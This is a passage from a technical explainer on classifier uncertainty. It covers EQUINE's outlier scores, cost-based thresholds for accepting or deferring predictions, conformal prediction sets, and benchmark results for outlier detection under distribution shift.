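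After EQUINE receives 30 examples of the new class, accuracy rises to 0.86 and the outlier scores of the new cluster fall. This last test is flawed because those 30 examples are also among the 100 points that test the model on the new class, although a comment in the code describes them as separate. The code generates the cluster twice, each time with 100 points and the same centre, spread and random seed. A seed fixes the output of a random number generator, so both calls produce identical points.

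The repeated points probably have little effect on accuracy. Even if the model got all 30 right, leaving them out would lower its accuracy only from 0.86 to about 0.85. The new cluster also lies far from the others, so fresh points from it would be easy to classify. The lower outlier scores are weaker evidence, because EQUINE estimates the density from a third of the examples, about ten per class, and for the new class those ten are also test points. Changing the seed in the second call would fix the problem.

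### The Gaussian-process version

EQUINE has a second version that replaces the prototypes with an approximate Gaussian process, following SNGP. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *EQUINE Toy Problem Example* runs it on the same kind of data. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.82, and the calibration error rose from 0.035 to 0.069, a smaller increase than with prototypes. Far from the training data, confidence dropped to about 25%, the same as guessing among four classes, while the original network's confidence was close to 100% nearly everywhere.

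This version instead calculates its outlier score by dividing the entropy of the class probabilities by the highest possible entropy, so the score reaches 1 when all classes are equally likely. An input far from the training data gets a high score because its probabilities are nearly equal.

But an ambiguous input also gets a high outlier score, even if it resembles the training data. The middle cluster of the toy data makes up a fifth of the training examples. Its labels are random, so the correct prediction there is 25% for each class. This gives an outlier score of 1, as high as for a point unlike anything in the training data. Among ScatterUQ's three cases, the application would therefore choose "out of distribution" for many inputs that belong under "class confusion".

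The prototype version is better at separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, so it is the better choice for a developer who needs to tell them apart. The separation is imperfect because an input halfway between two classes is also further than usual from both prototypes. If both kinds of input go to the same human reviewer, the difference matters less, and the Gaussian-process version had better calibration in these examples.

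EQUINE also doesn't apply the spectral normalization that SNGP uses to limit feature collapse, so the developers warn that results may vary. The prototype version has the same weakness because it also relies on distances between features.

### Use on encrypted network traffic

The most realistic test of the method is the study in which Jorgensen and colleagues developed it. Companies monitor their networks for intrusions, but encryption hides the content of the traffic, and a virtual private network (VPN) also hides which connections the traffic contains. The size and timing of the data packets remain visible and differ between, for example, a video stream and a file transfer. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise the type of application from these patterns.

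They recorded 272 hours of traffic from ten applications in five categories: streaming, phone calls, chat, file transfer, and remote control of another computer. They cut each connection into windows of about 41 seconds and described each window with 129 numbers, such as the average time between packets. The neural network is tiny by current standards, with fewer than 30,000 adjustable weights, and trains in minutes.

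On held-out windows, the F1-score was 0.98. This version of the score equals accuracy when every input has exactly one label. About 70% of the windows are chat, so a classifier that always predicted "chat" would score about 0.70. Performance was good in the smaller categories too. The most common mistake was labeling file transfers as phone calls, which happened for 3% of file transfers. With a tenth of the training data, the score was still nearly 0.96 and the calibration error was about 0.04, so prototypes don't necessarily cause the poor calibration seen in the toy example. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that the small network, dropout and the prototypes themselves all helped.

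All of that traffic came from a laboratory set-up. The researchers then moved the trained model to a working company network, where the outlier score had to do its job:

- A streaming application and a phone-call application kept high accuracy and low uncertainty.
- Two unfamiliar file-transfer applications got high outlier scores although their category was known. After retraining, the model could identify them.
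- Zoom video calls belonged to no known category, and the model flagged more than 77% of them as significantly out of distribution.

The researchers then retrained the model on about two hours of labelled Zoom traffic. Retraining took less than five minutes and reduced the flagged share to 26%. This is a clear improvement, but if "significantly" refers to the usual 5% level, only about 5% of familiar traffic should be flagged, so much of the Zoom traffic would still have scored as unusual. Before retraining, the model failed to flag nearly a quarter of the traffic from a completely new category, so an analyst could not have relied on the flags to catch every new application.

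The outlier score rose for both the file-transfer applications, a covariate shift, and Zoom, a semantic shift, but it did not show which kind of shift had occurred. Someone still had to look at the traffic to decide whether the model needed more examples of an existing category or a new category.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *EQUINE Example on VPN/NonVPN Network Application Traffic Dataset (VNAT)* is a shorter public example that uses the same recordings. Its model learns three of the five categories and treats file transfers and phone calls as outliers. It classifies whole connections, which is easier than classifying 41-second windows, and is 95% accurate. According to the accompanying text, most outliers should score in the top 5% of the scale. The example discards short connections, which leaves only 42 outliers, so the result would have a wide margin of error.

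No one outside MIT Lincoln Laboratory seems to have published an evaluation of EQUINE. Its outlier score is based on the relative Mahalanobis distance, which has been tested independently, including in the comparison by Guglielmo and Masana described earlier. But those tests used ordinary classifiers, so they don't show whether training with prototypes improves the score. A developer can check this for a particular model by computing the same distance on the original network's features and comparing the two scores on the kinds of outliers the model is likely to receive.

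## Setting thresholds: when to accept, defer or reject a prediction

EQUINE and most other libraries return scores and leave developers to set the thresholds. These thresholds determine which predictions an application accepts, which it defers to a human reviewer, and which inputs it rejects because no known class seems to fit. Developers can set the threshold for a calibrated confidence score by weighing the harm of an error against the effort of a review, but the threshold for an outlier score also depends on how common outliers are, which developers seldom know in advance.

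### The cost rule for confidence

Suppose an error costs 20 and a human review costs 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it costs 20(1 − p) on average, while a review always costs 1. Accepting is cheaper when

20(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.95

In general, the threshold is 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces this formula, known as Chow's rule, to a 1970 paper. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a developer doesn't need exact prices.

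The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4, and the threshold falls to 0.93.

Some errors can also be more harmful than others. A screening test might assign a loss of 100 to a missed disease, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With these values, the application should accept "healthy" only when its confidence is above 0.99, but "disease" when its confidence is above 0.80. In general, the application should choose the answer with the lowest expected loss and accept it if that loss is below the loss for a review.

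Chow's rule works only when confidence is calibrated, because p in the formula is the true probability that the answer is right. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.96 are right only 88% of the time, the rule accepts them at an expected cost of 0.8 each, but their actual average cost is 2.4. Underconfidence also wastes money. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 are right 97% of the time, the rule sends each one to review at a cost of 1, although accepting it would cost 0.6 on average.

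Calibration matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8. Once the probability is known to be above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't affect the decision. A developer with a threshold of 0.95 should therefore check the accuracy of answers just above and below 0.95, since ECE over all answers can be low even when calibration there is poor.

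### The risk-coverage curve

Often nobody can assign a numerical loss to an error, but people can agree on a target, such as an error rate of at most 5%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that minimising overall expected loss, answering as many inputs as possible at a given error rate, and minimising errors at a given coverage all lead to the same kind of rule. Each accepts an answer when that answer's expected loss is below a threshold, and only the threshold differs. When the threshold is set from a target, the score has to rank answers correctly but doesn't need to be calibrated.

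The risk-coverage curve shows what each threshold would achieve. To draw it, a developer sorts labelled cases by confidence and accepts them one at a time from the top. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Here are ten invented cases:

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
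| 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.92 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.88 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.81 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.74 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.66 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

At a threshold of 0.81, the model answers 70% of these inputs and gets 14% of those answers wrong. At 0.97, it answers fewer inputs and gets a third of them wrong, because one of the three accepted predictions is a confident mistake. The error rate among accepted predictions (the selective risk) therefore doesn't always fall as the threshold rises.

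The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, which is 0.187 here, and lower is better. It is the most common summary in research, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that it gives too much weight to confident mistakes. In the table, the mistake at 0.97 accounts for 0.143 of the 0.187. If that mistake moved up two places to the top of the list, its contribution would roughly double to 0.293.

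Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all cases, instead of only the accepted ones. Here it is 0.12, the chance that a randomly chosen input is both wrong and accepted when the coverage is also random. The same mistake contributes 0.08, and moving it to the top of the ranking would raise that only to 0.10. Switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues tested.

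Both areas are useful for comparing scores. Neither helps to pick a threshold, which requires the curve itself.

### Leaving a margin for sampling error

The simplest way to reach a 5% error rate is to choose the lowest threshold with at most 5% errors on labelled cases. But the observed error rate varies by chance, and this method favours thresholds whose observed rate happens to be lower than their true rate. A safer method calculates an upper bound on the true error rate and compares it with the target.

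If a threshold accepts m cases and k of them are wrong, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would occur only 5% of the time. In software, it is the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled cases:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
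| 0.90 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.85 | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 6.6% |

A threshold of 0.85 meets the target exactly on these cases, but the true error rate could easily be higher. Using the bound raises the threshold to 0.90, which means reviewing another 100 cases in every 1,000. Even with no mistakes, it takes 59 accepted cases to support a claim that the error rate is at most 5%, and 299 to support a claim of at most 1%.

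Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so checking many thresholds raises the chance that at least one bound is too low. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, the bound for 0.90 rises to about 5.3%, and only 0.95 still passes. The developer can avoid this correction by deciding in advance to test the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the developer would again choose 0.90.

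*ShiftGuard* (2026) treats each combination of scoring method, threshold and calibration set size as a rule, calculates a corrected upper bound on each rule's error rate, and then picks the rule that accepts the most calibration cases. With 95% probability, every rule's true error rate is no higher than its bound. This holds only if the calibration cases and future inputs come from the same population, and if the developer fixes the model, scores and candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.

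Guaranteed thresholds for deep networks go back at least to *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. *Learn then Test* (2021) also uses exact binomial probabilities. Its ImageNet example has 5,000 calibration images, 1,001 candidate thresholds and a target error rate of 15%.

Some newer methods give a weaker guarantee. *LEC* (2025) keeps the error rate among accepted answers below the target on average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set may still exceed it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends a similar guarantee to selective prediction, where the proof must account for dips and rises like those in the ten-case table. An average guarantee usually allows higher coverage, but the upper bound is the better choice if one bad threshold would do serious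 harm.

### The threshold for outliers

An outlier threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs keeps flagging the other 5%, even if no outlier ever arrives.

Suppose an application receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them are outliers, and the threshold catches 80% of the outliers. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 outliers, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs, or 495. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are right. The general formula is

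share of alarms that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of outliers among all inputs, T is the share of outliers caught and F is the share of normal inputs flagged. With the same detector, the results vary enormously with π:

| Share of outliers | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
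| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row. Research tests also tend to use a far higher proportion of outliers than most applications receive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one outlier for every five normal inputs in its tests. At that ratio, 76% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

The base rate can even reverse which of two detectors looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, where the same arithmetic applies. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. In computer security, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a warning from 2000 that intrusion detectors need very low false alarm rates, and argues that researchers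 should study false alarms as closely as correct ones.

A threshold can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. If an accepted outlier costs 20 and a review costs 1, reviewing the 575 alarms costs 575 and saves 1,600. If only 0.1% of inputs were outliers, the reviews would cost about 508 and save only 160. Reviewing the alarms saves more than it costs when more than 5% of them are right. This 5% is the ratio of the review cost to the outlier cost, the same ratio that sets Chow's threshold. To make half the alarms right at a base rate of 1%, F would have to fall from 5% to 0.8%, and the stricter threshold would also catch fewer outliers.

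The 5% false alarm rate is an average over classes, as *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. If the threshold flags 2% of cats and 8% of dogs, the overall rate is 5% when the two are equally common. If dogs later make up 80% of the photographs, the rate rises to 6.8%, even though the photographs of each animal look the same as before. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class reduces this effect but requires enough normal examples for each one.

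### Combining the two scores

A simple policy applies one threshold after the other, much as EQUINE's sliders do. It rejects inputs whose outlier score is above the outlier threshold, defers the others to a reviewer if their confidence is below 0.95, and accepts the rest.

Confidence alone is not enough to identify inputs from unknown classes, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Suppose a photograph has a 90% chance of showing a fox, a 9% chance of showing a dog and a 1% chance of showing a cat. A perfect cat-dog classifier divides the probability between dog and cat only, so it gives dog a confidence of 0.9, although "dog" has only a 9% chance of being right. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that, because of this effect, any fixed confidence threshold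 can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when unknown classes are present.

The two-step policy can accept an input that narrowly passes both tests but is still too risky. If q is the probability that an input is an outlier, the answer is right with probability (1 − q)p. With p = 0.96 and q = 0.02, the separate risks are 4% and 2%, both below 5%, but the combined risk is about 6%, so a review would be the better choice.

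With the same costs for a wrong answer and an accepted outlier, we can rewrite the condition (1 − q)p > 0.95 as

(1 − p) + 0.95 · (π / (1 − π)) · g < 0.05

where g is how many times more likely the input is among outliers than among normal inputs. With outliers at 1% and g = 2, the left side is 0.059 for p = 0.96 and 0.039 for p = 0.98, so the application should accept only the second. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that the best rule has this form for a closely related problem. It adds the expected error and the ratio g, with a weight that depends on the costs. A developer can use the sum to decide whether to accept an answer and still look at the separate scores to decide between deferring and rejecting.

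In practice, nobody knows g because it depends on the outliers that will arrive, and an ordinary outlier score is only a rough substitute. Franc and colleagues also prove that no method can learn a nearly optimal rule from normal data alone for every possible kind of outlier. For example, a classifier trained on cat and dog photographs might later receive photographs of foxes or of airplanes, which would require different rules even though the training data is the same.

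The substitute can do real damage. Narasimhan and colleagues combined softmax confidence with two outlier scores on ImageNet, using equal numbers of normal inputs and outliers. One score was the total size of the features. The other was the leftover part of the features that ViM uses. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve for four of their eight sets of outliers, counting accepted outliers as errors with three times the weight of wrong answers:

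| Outliers | Confidence alone | With feature size | With leftover part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| Tissue samples | 0.218 | 0.283 | 0.149 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

Adding feature size worsened the results on all eight sets, while adding the leftover part improved them on five and worsened them on three. The combined rule is therefore optimal only with good inputs, and a developer should compare it with plain confidence before adopting it.

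Unlabelled inputs recorded from the running system can help estimate g. A second classifier learns to tell them apart from the original training data, and its output can be converted into the ratio. In CIFAR-100 tests by Narasimhan and colleagues, this approach ranked first on five of seven outlier sets when the recorded outliers came from the same source as the test outliers, but in only three of ten tests when the sources differed.

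Another shortcut is to standardise both scores and add them, as CORE does with its two parts. The parts can cancel, although Yang and colleagues describe the sum as flagging an input when either part is unusual. An input three standard deviations below average on one part and three above on the other gets a total of zero, the same as an input that is average on both. Two separate thresholds would flag the first input.

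Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that adding an outlier score to softmax confidence helped substantially with far outliers but only marginally with near ones. Their main measure uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on the test data itself. The candidate pairs always include one equivalent to using a single score, so two scores cannot do worse than one by this measure. In practice, the developer has to choose the thresholds before seeing the outliers, and two scores can then do worse than one.

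Better outlier detection can make the combined decisions worse, according to *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). A detector with a good AUROC may still be a poor filter if it flags many inputs the classifier would have got right and misses those it gets wrong. The paper also found that the ranking of methods changes with the share of outliers and the weight given to each type of error, so a test should use values close to those expected in the application.

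### Conformal prediction

Instead of accepting or deferring one answer, an application can return a set of labels by conformal prediction. In the split version, with 99 labelled calibration cases that the network did not train on and an error target of 10%, the procedure is:

1. For each calibration case, calculate a score that is high when the network does badly. The simplest is 1 minus the probability it gave to the right class.
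2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n cases and an error target α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new input, calculate the same score for every class as if that class were the right one.
4. Return all the classes whose score is no higher than the one from step 2.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.18 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit give the set "cat or dog", while 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give just "cat".

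If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new case's score for the right class is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all the scores. It has a 90% probability of falling in the first 90 positions, and in exactly those cases the set includes the right label. Ties can only raise the probability. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but the sets from a bad network will be large.

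The 90% is an average over calibration sets and new inputs. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a rate of 87% would not be unusual. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, not to each input or group. The new score is ranked among all the calibration scores, so a high rate of correct sets on easy inputs can make up for a low rate on hard ones. If 80% of inputs are easy and their sets contain the right label 97% of the time, the rate for the hard inputs can be as low as 62% and the average will still be 90%. A developer can calibrate separately for each known group that has enough labelled cases, though prediction sets can still affect groups unequally.

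A related mistake is to accept every single-label set and assume that 90% of those answers are right. Out of 100 inputs, 60 might get a single label and 40 a larger set. If all 40 larger sets contain the right label and 50 of the 60 single labels are right, the overall rate is 90%, but only 83% of the single labels are right. Anyone who needs an error rate for accepted answers should use the upper bound described earlier.

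The guarantee fails under shift because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking. At night, for example, the network may give the right class a lower probability, which moves its score towards the top of the ranking and can exclude the class from the set. Under semantic shift, the right label isn't among the known classes, so no set can contain it.

Much recent research tries to make prediction sets smaller for easy inputs and larger for hard ones. In *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) multiply each conformal score by a factor that grows with the input's log-sum-exp value. This tightens the threshold for inputs that look familiar and loosens it for the rest. The coverage guarantee still holds because they scale the calibration scores in the same way.

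They tested this with existing scores including APS (adaptive prediction sets), which adds up the class probabilities from the largest down to the class in question, and RAPS, which also penalises classes far down the list. On CIFAR-100, with an error target of 5%, the new factor reduced the average RAPS set from 8.17 labels to 6.18, and the sets still contained the right label 95% of the time. With a target of 10%, the average stayed at 3.13 labels, so the benefit depends on how strict the target is.

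At the 5% target, the average RAPS set contained 8.95 labels for ordinary inputs and 9.05 for photographs of places, which belong to none of the CIFAR-100 classes. That difference is well within the variation between runs. The average APS set grew from 14.9 labels to 93.4 out of 100, which is a clear warning. Because RAPS gives sets of much the same size to both kinds of input, an application that uses it still needs a separate outlier threshold.

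## Testing the scores on shifted and unfamiliar data

Thresholds and prediction sets keep their guarantees only while new inputs resemble the calibration data, so before release a developer should also test the model on data that differs from it in known ways. In published tests of this kind, scores that work well on ordinary data often do much worse on shifted data. Researchers have also made far less progress on outliers that resemble the known classes than on outliers that look nothing like them.

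### Building the test

A test for the cat-dog classifier could use five sets of images:

| Test set | Example | Best outcome | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out data | Photographs from the usual sources | A right answer, accepted | Accuracy, ECE, ranking of errors, share flagged |
| Corrupted copies | The same photographs, blurred or darkened | A right answer, or low confidence | The same, for each strength of corruption |
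| New site or time | Photographs from a new phone or a later year | A right answer, or low confidence | The same |
| Near outliers | Foxes and wolves | A flag | AUROC against ordinary data, share accepted |
| Far outliers | Airplanes and bowls of soup | A flag | The same |

"Ranking of errors" is a score's AUROC for separating the model's wrong answers from its right ones. The AUROC is worth computing for the outlier score as well as the confidence score, because some outlier scores rank errors badly.

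Corrupted copies of labelled data take almost no work to prepare, since each copy keeps the label of the original. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the OpenOOD library's benchmark, which includes 10,000 corrupted ImageNet photographs, drawn evenly from 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. A developer should report each strength separately, because an average over all five can hide the strength at which the scores stop working. Data from a new site or a later date takes more work because it needs fresh labels, but corrupted copies can't replace it, since nobody knows in advance exactly what a new hospital's machine, for example, will change.

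The outliers also need checking. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one collection because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes, which the network had been trained to recognise. They also left out two popular collections whose images contain obvious artefacts, since a score can detect the artefacts rather than the unfamiliar content. For NINCO, one of their sets of near outliers, its creators inspected all 5,879 images to make sure none contained an ImageNet class.

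Outliers used for tuning should not share classes with the outliers in the final test. The OpenOOD benchmark follows this rule, but its tuning outliers for ImageNet come from the same photo collection as one of its far test sets. Scores with many tunable settings may therefore look slightly better than they would on outliers from an unrelated source.

The developer should fix both thresholds before the test and then apply them unchanged to every set. Here are some invented results:

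| Test set | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 80% | 1% |
| Dark photographs | 65% | 9% |
| Foxes | 40% | 100% |

Keeping the sets separate lets the developer work out the error rate for any mixture of inputs. If 90% of inputs are ordinary, 9% are dark and 1% are foxes, the application accepts 78% of them and gets 2.1% of those wrong. With 70% ordinary, 25% dark and 5% foxes, it gets 5.4% of the accepted inputs wrong and misses a 5% target. A single pooled result would describe only the mixture in the test.

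Small test sets make these rates uncertain. With 200 foxes, the 40% acceptance rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

People can defeat both confidence scores and outlier scores by deliberately altering inputs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that existing outlier detectors are easy to defeat this way. A good result on the five sets above is therefore not evidence of resistance to attack.

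### Confidence under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) is the best-known early test of confidence scores under shift. It compared several methods on increasingly shifted test data, including corrupted images. For all the methods, calibration generally got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted data but much less well under strong shift. Deep ensembles performed best under shift on most measures.

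The earlier two-class example shows why temperature scaling has this problem. The network had a gap of 4 between its logits and was right 90% of the time, so the fitted temperature was 1.8 and the confidence 0.90. Suppose that on night-time photographs the gap shrinks to 3 and accuracy falls to 70%. Dividing 3 by 1.8 gives a gap of 1.7 and a confidence of 0.84, which is 14 points too high. The right temperature for these photographs would be about 3.5, but the developer needs labelled night-time photographs to find it.

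How much calibration worsens under shift depends on the network. In a 2021 comparison, Minderer and colleagues found that recent image models were well calibrated and that their calibration worsened less under shift than that of earlier generations. But those models were for ordinary photographs, and newer work suggests that the finding may not hold for other kinds of image.

In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues compared two types of image of the same slices of prostate tissue. One was a colour image of stained tissue, the usual method in pathology. The other was an infrared image with ten channels, which record how strongly the tissue absorbs light at ten wavelengths and so carry information about its chemistry. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each type of image to recognise small squares of tissue that contain a tumour. They tested the networks on patients whose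 tissue was not in the training data, and repeated this with 15 different splits.

| Images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% | 0.11 |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% | 0.16 |

The infrared network was less accurate and less well calibrated. If both networks were overconfident throughout, these figures imply an average confidence of about 0.95 for stained tissue and 0.92 for infrared. The gap in confidence between the two networks would then be less than half the gap in accuracy.

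The difference isn't due to a lack of information in the infrared images, because a classifier reached 83.2% when Oh and colleagues trained it on imitation stained images that another network had made from them. The infrared classifier seems to have learned only the easiest part of the task. Oh and colleagues shrank each image until only its average colour or spectrum remained, enlarged it to the original size and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained tissue but by less than half a point on infrared, which shows that the infrared classifier was making almost no use of the tissue's shape and texture.

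This also affected the outlier scores. Oh and colleagues calculated 11 of them, including the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and ViM. They rejected the highest-scoring 1% to 90% of inputs and compared the calibration of the rest with the calibration after rejecting inputs at random. The infrared network did worse with all 11. They suggest that the hard cases differ from the others in subtle details of tissue structure, such as the shape of the glands. A network that ignores structure gives those cases ordinary features, so distances between features cannot mark them as unusual.

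The study covers one diagnostic task and tests only a shift from some patients to others, so it doesn't measure what happens at a new hospital. It also reports calibration errors without error bars. Its most useful lesson for developers is that such a failure is easy to miss, because an accuracy of 76% looks acceptable without the stained images for comparison. Anyone can check a new kind of data as Oh and colleagues did, by removing part of the input and retraining. If accuracy hardly changes, the network isn't using that part, and neither score can respond to anything unusual in it.

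Most of the methods that Oh and colleagues tried for making networks more robust raised accuracy on infrared images by only two to four points, leaving it below the 83.2% for imitation stained images. Researchers developed these methods mainly on ordinary photographs.

### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD

For outlier scores, the OpenOOD benchmark is the most useful starting point, because it puts nearly 40 methods through the same test. On ImageNet, the near outliers are NINCO and a larger set of 49,000 images from classes that resemble ImageNet's. The far outliers are photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, pictures of textures, and a varied set of web photographs. The table shows the AUROC of seven scores, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

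| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

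No score is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of the seven on ImageNet and by far the worst on CIFAR-10. On near outliers, the nearest-neighbour distance is the best score for CIFAR-10 and the worst for ImageNet. A developer who picks a score from a published ranking is therefore assuming that their data resembles the data used for that ranking.

On ImageNet, nearly all the progress since the softmax baseline has been on far outliers. Softmax ranks a far outlier below a normal image 15% of the time, and ASH reduces this to 4%. For near outliers, the rate falls only from 24% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far outliers. With a thousand varied classes, it is also hard to say which outliers are semantically close, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet outlier sets into near and far by how badly existing scores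 did on them. This sorting guaranteed that near outliers would be harder, but it does not explain why newer scores improved so much less on them.

On ImageNet, methods that change how the network is trained generally did no better than scores applied to an ordinary network, but training on altered images could make a good score better. AugMix, which trains on several distorted and blended versions of each image, raised the near-outlier AUROC of ASH from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result in the benchmark. It raised the AUROC of the softmax score only from 0.760 to 0.775. Zhang and colleagues think that varied training images make the network rely more on features that reflect what an image shows, and less on accidental patterns that outliers can also contain.

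Larger pretrained models also help. Zhang and colleagues took DINOv2, a model trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. It detected both near and far outliers better than an ordinary ImageNet network of the same type. CLIP, used without ImageNet training, was much better on far outliers but had mixed results on near ones. Switching from a convolutional network to an ordinary transformer did not clearly improve outlier detection, although the transformers were five points more accurate. In the earlier comparisons, newer scores such as CORE and RAS depended less on the architecture.

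### When the normal inputs have shifted too

In the standard test, all the normal images come from the usual ImageNet test set. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which keeps the same outliers but adds three kinds of shifted images to the normal ones: the corrupted photographs, ImageNet objects in other styles, such as paintings, and newly gathered photographs of the same classes. With a good outlier score, the shifted images should still count as normal, because their classes are known.

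The AUROC of most scores fell by more than 0.10 on near outliers. Softmax fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near outliers and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far outliers. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, dropped the least, from 0.729 to 0.662, but it started lower. The best near-outlier result was 0.697, from AugMix combined with SHE, a score that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

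Even these figures understate the problem, because they still include the usual test images. The AUROC for a mixture of normal images is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by the number of images in each. The usual test set has 45,000 images, and the three shifted collections have about 50,000 in total. For softmax, this implies an AUROC on the shifted images alone of about 0.47 for near outliers and 0.61 for far ones. The near-outlier figure is below 0.5, which means that a shifted picture of a known class gets a higher outlier score than a near outlier slightly more than half the time.

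The network's accuracy falls from 76.2% on the usual images to 54.4% on the mixture, so by the same calculation it gets only about 35% of the shifted images right. A flag on a painting of a dog counts as a false alarm in this test, but about two times out of three it would have stopped a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues object to such flags because a person sorting pictures would not call a blurred dog unknown, and because flagging it wastes any ability the classifier has to recognise it. Their objection is fair when the classifier is right, but most applications benefit from having a wrong answer flagged.

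### Detecting errors as well as outliers

Hofman and colleagues used their library, probly, to test 23 methods and a plain network on selective prediction and outlier detection. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and repeated each test three times. For selective prediction, they rejected a growing share of the inputs, starting with those with the highest total uncertainty, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. For outlier detection, they scored inputs by each method's measure of epistemic uncertainty. The near outliers were the two sets from OpenOOD, and the far outliers were iNaturalist and textures.

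| Method | Selective prediction | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
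| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Only six of the 23 methods did better than the plain network at selective prediction. The best of them, the deep ensemble, reduced the average error rate from 7.3% to 6.5%. Some of that gain may come from more accurate answers, since this measure combines accuracy with the ranking of errors. Training an ensemble of ten networks took about 25 hours, compared with three hours for one network.

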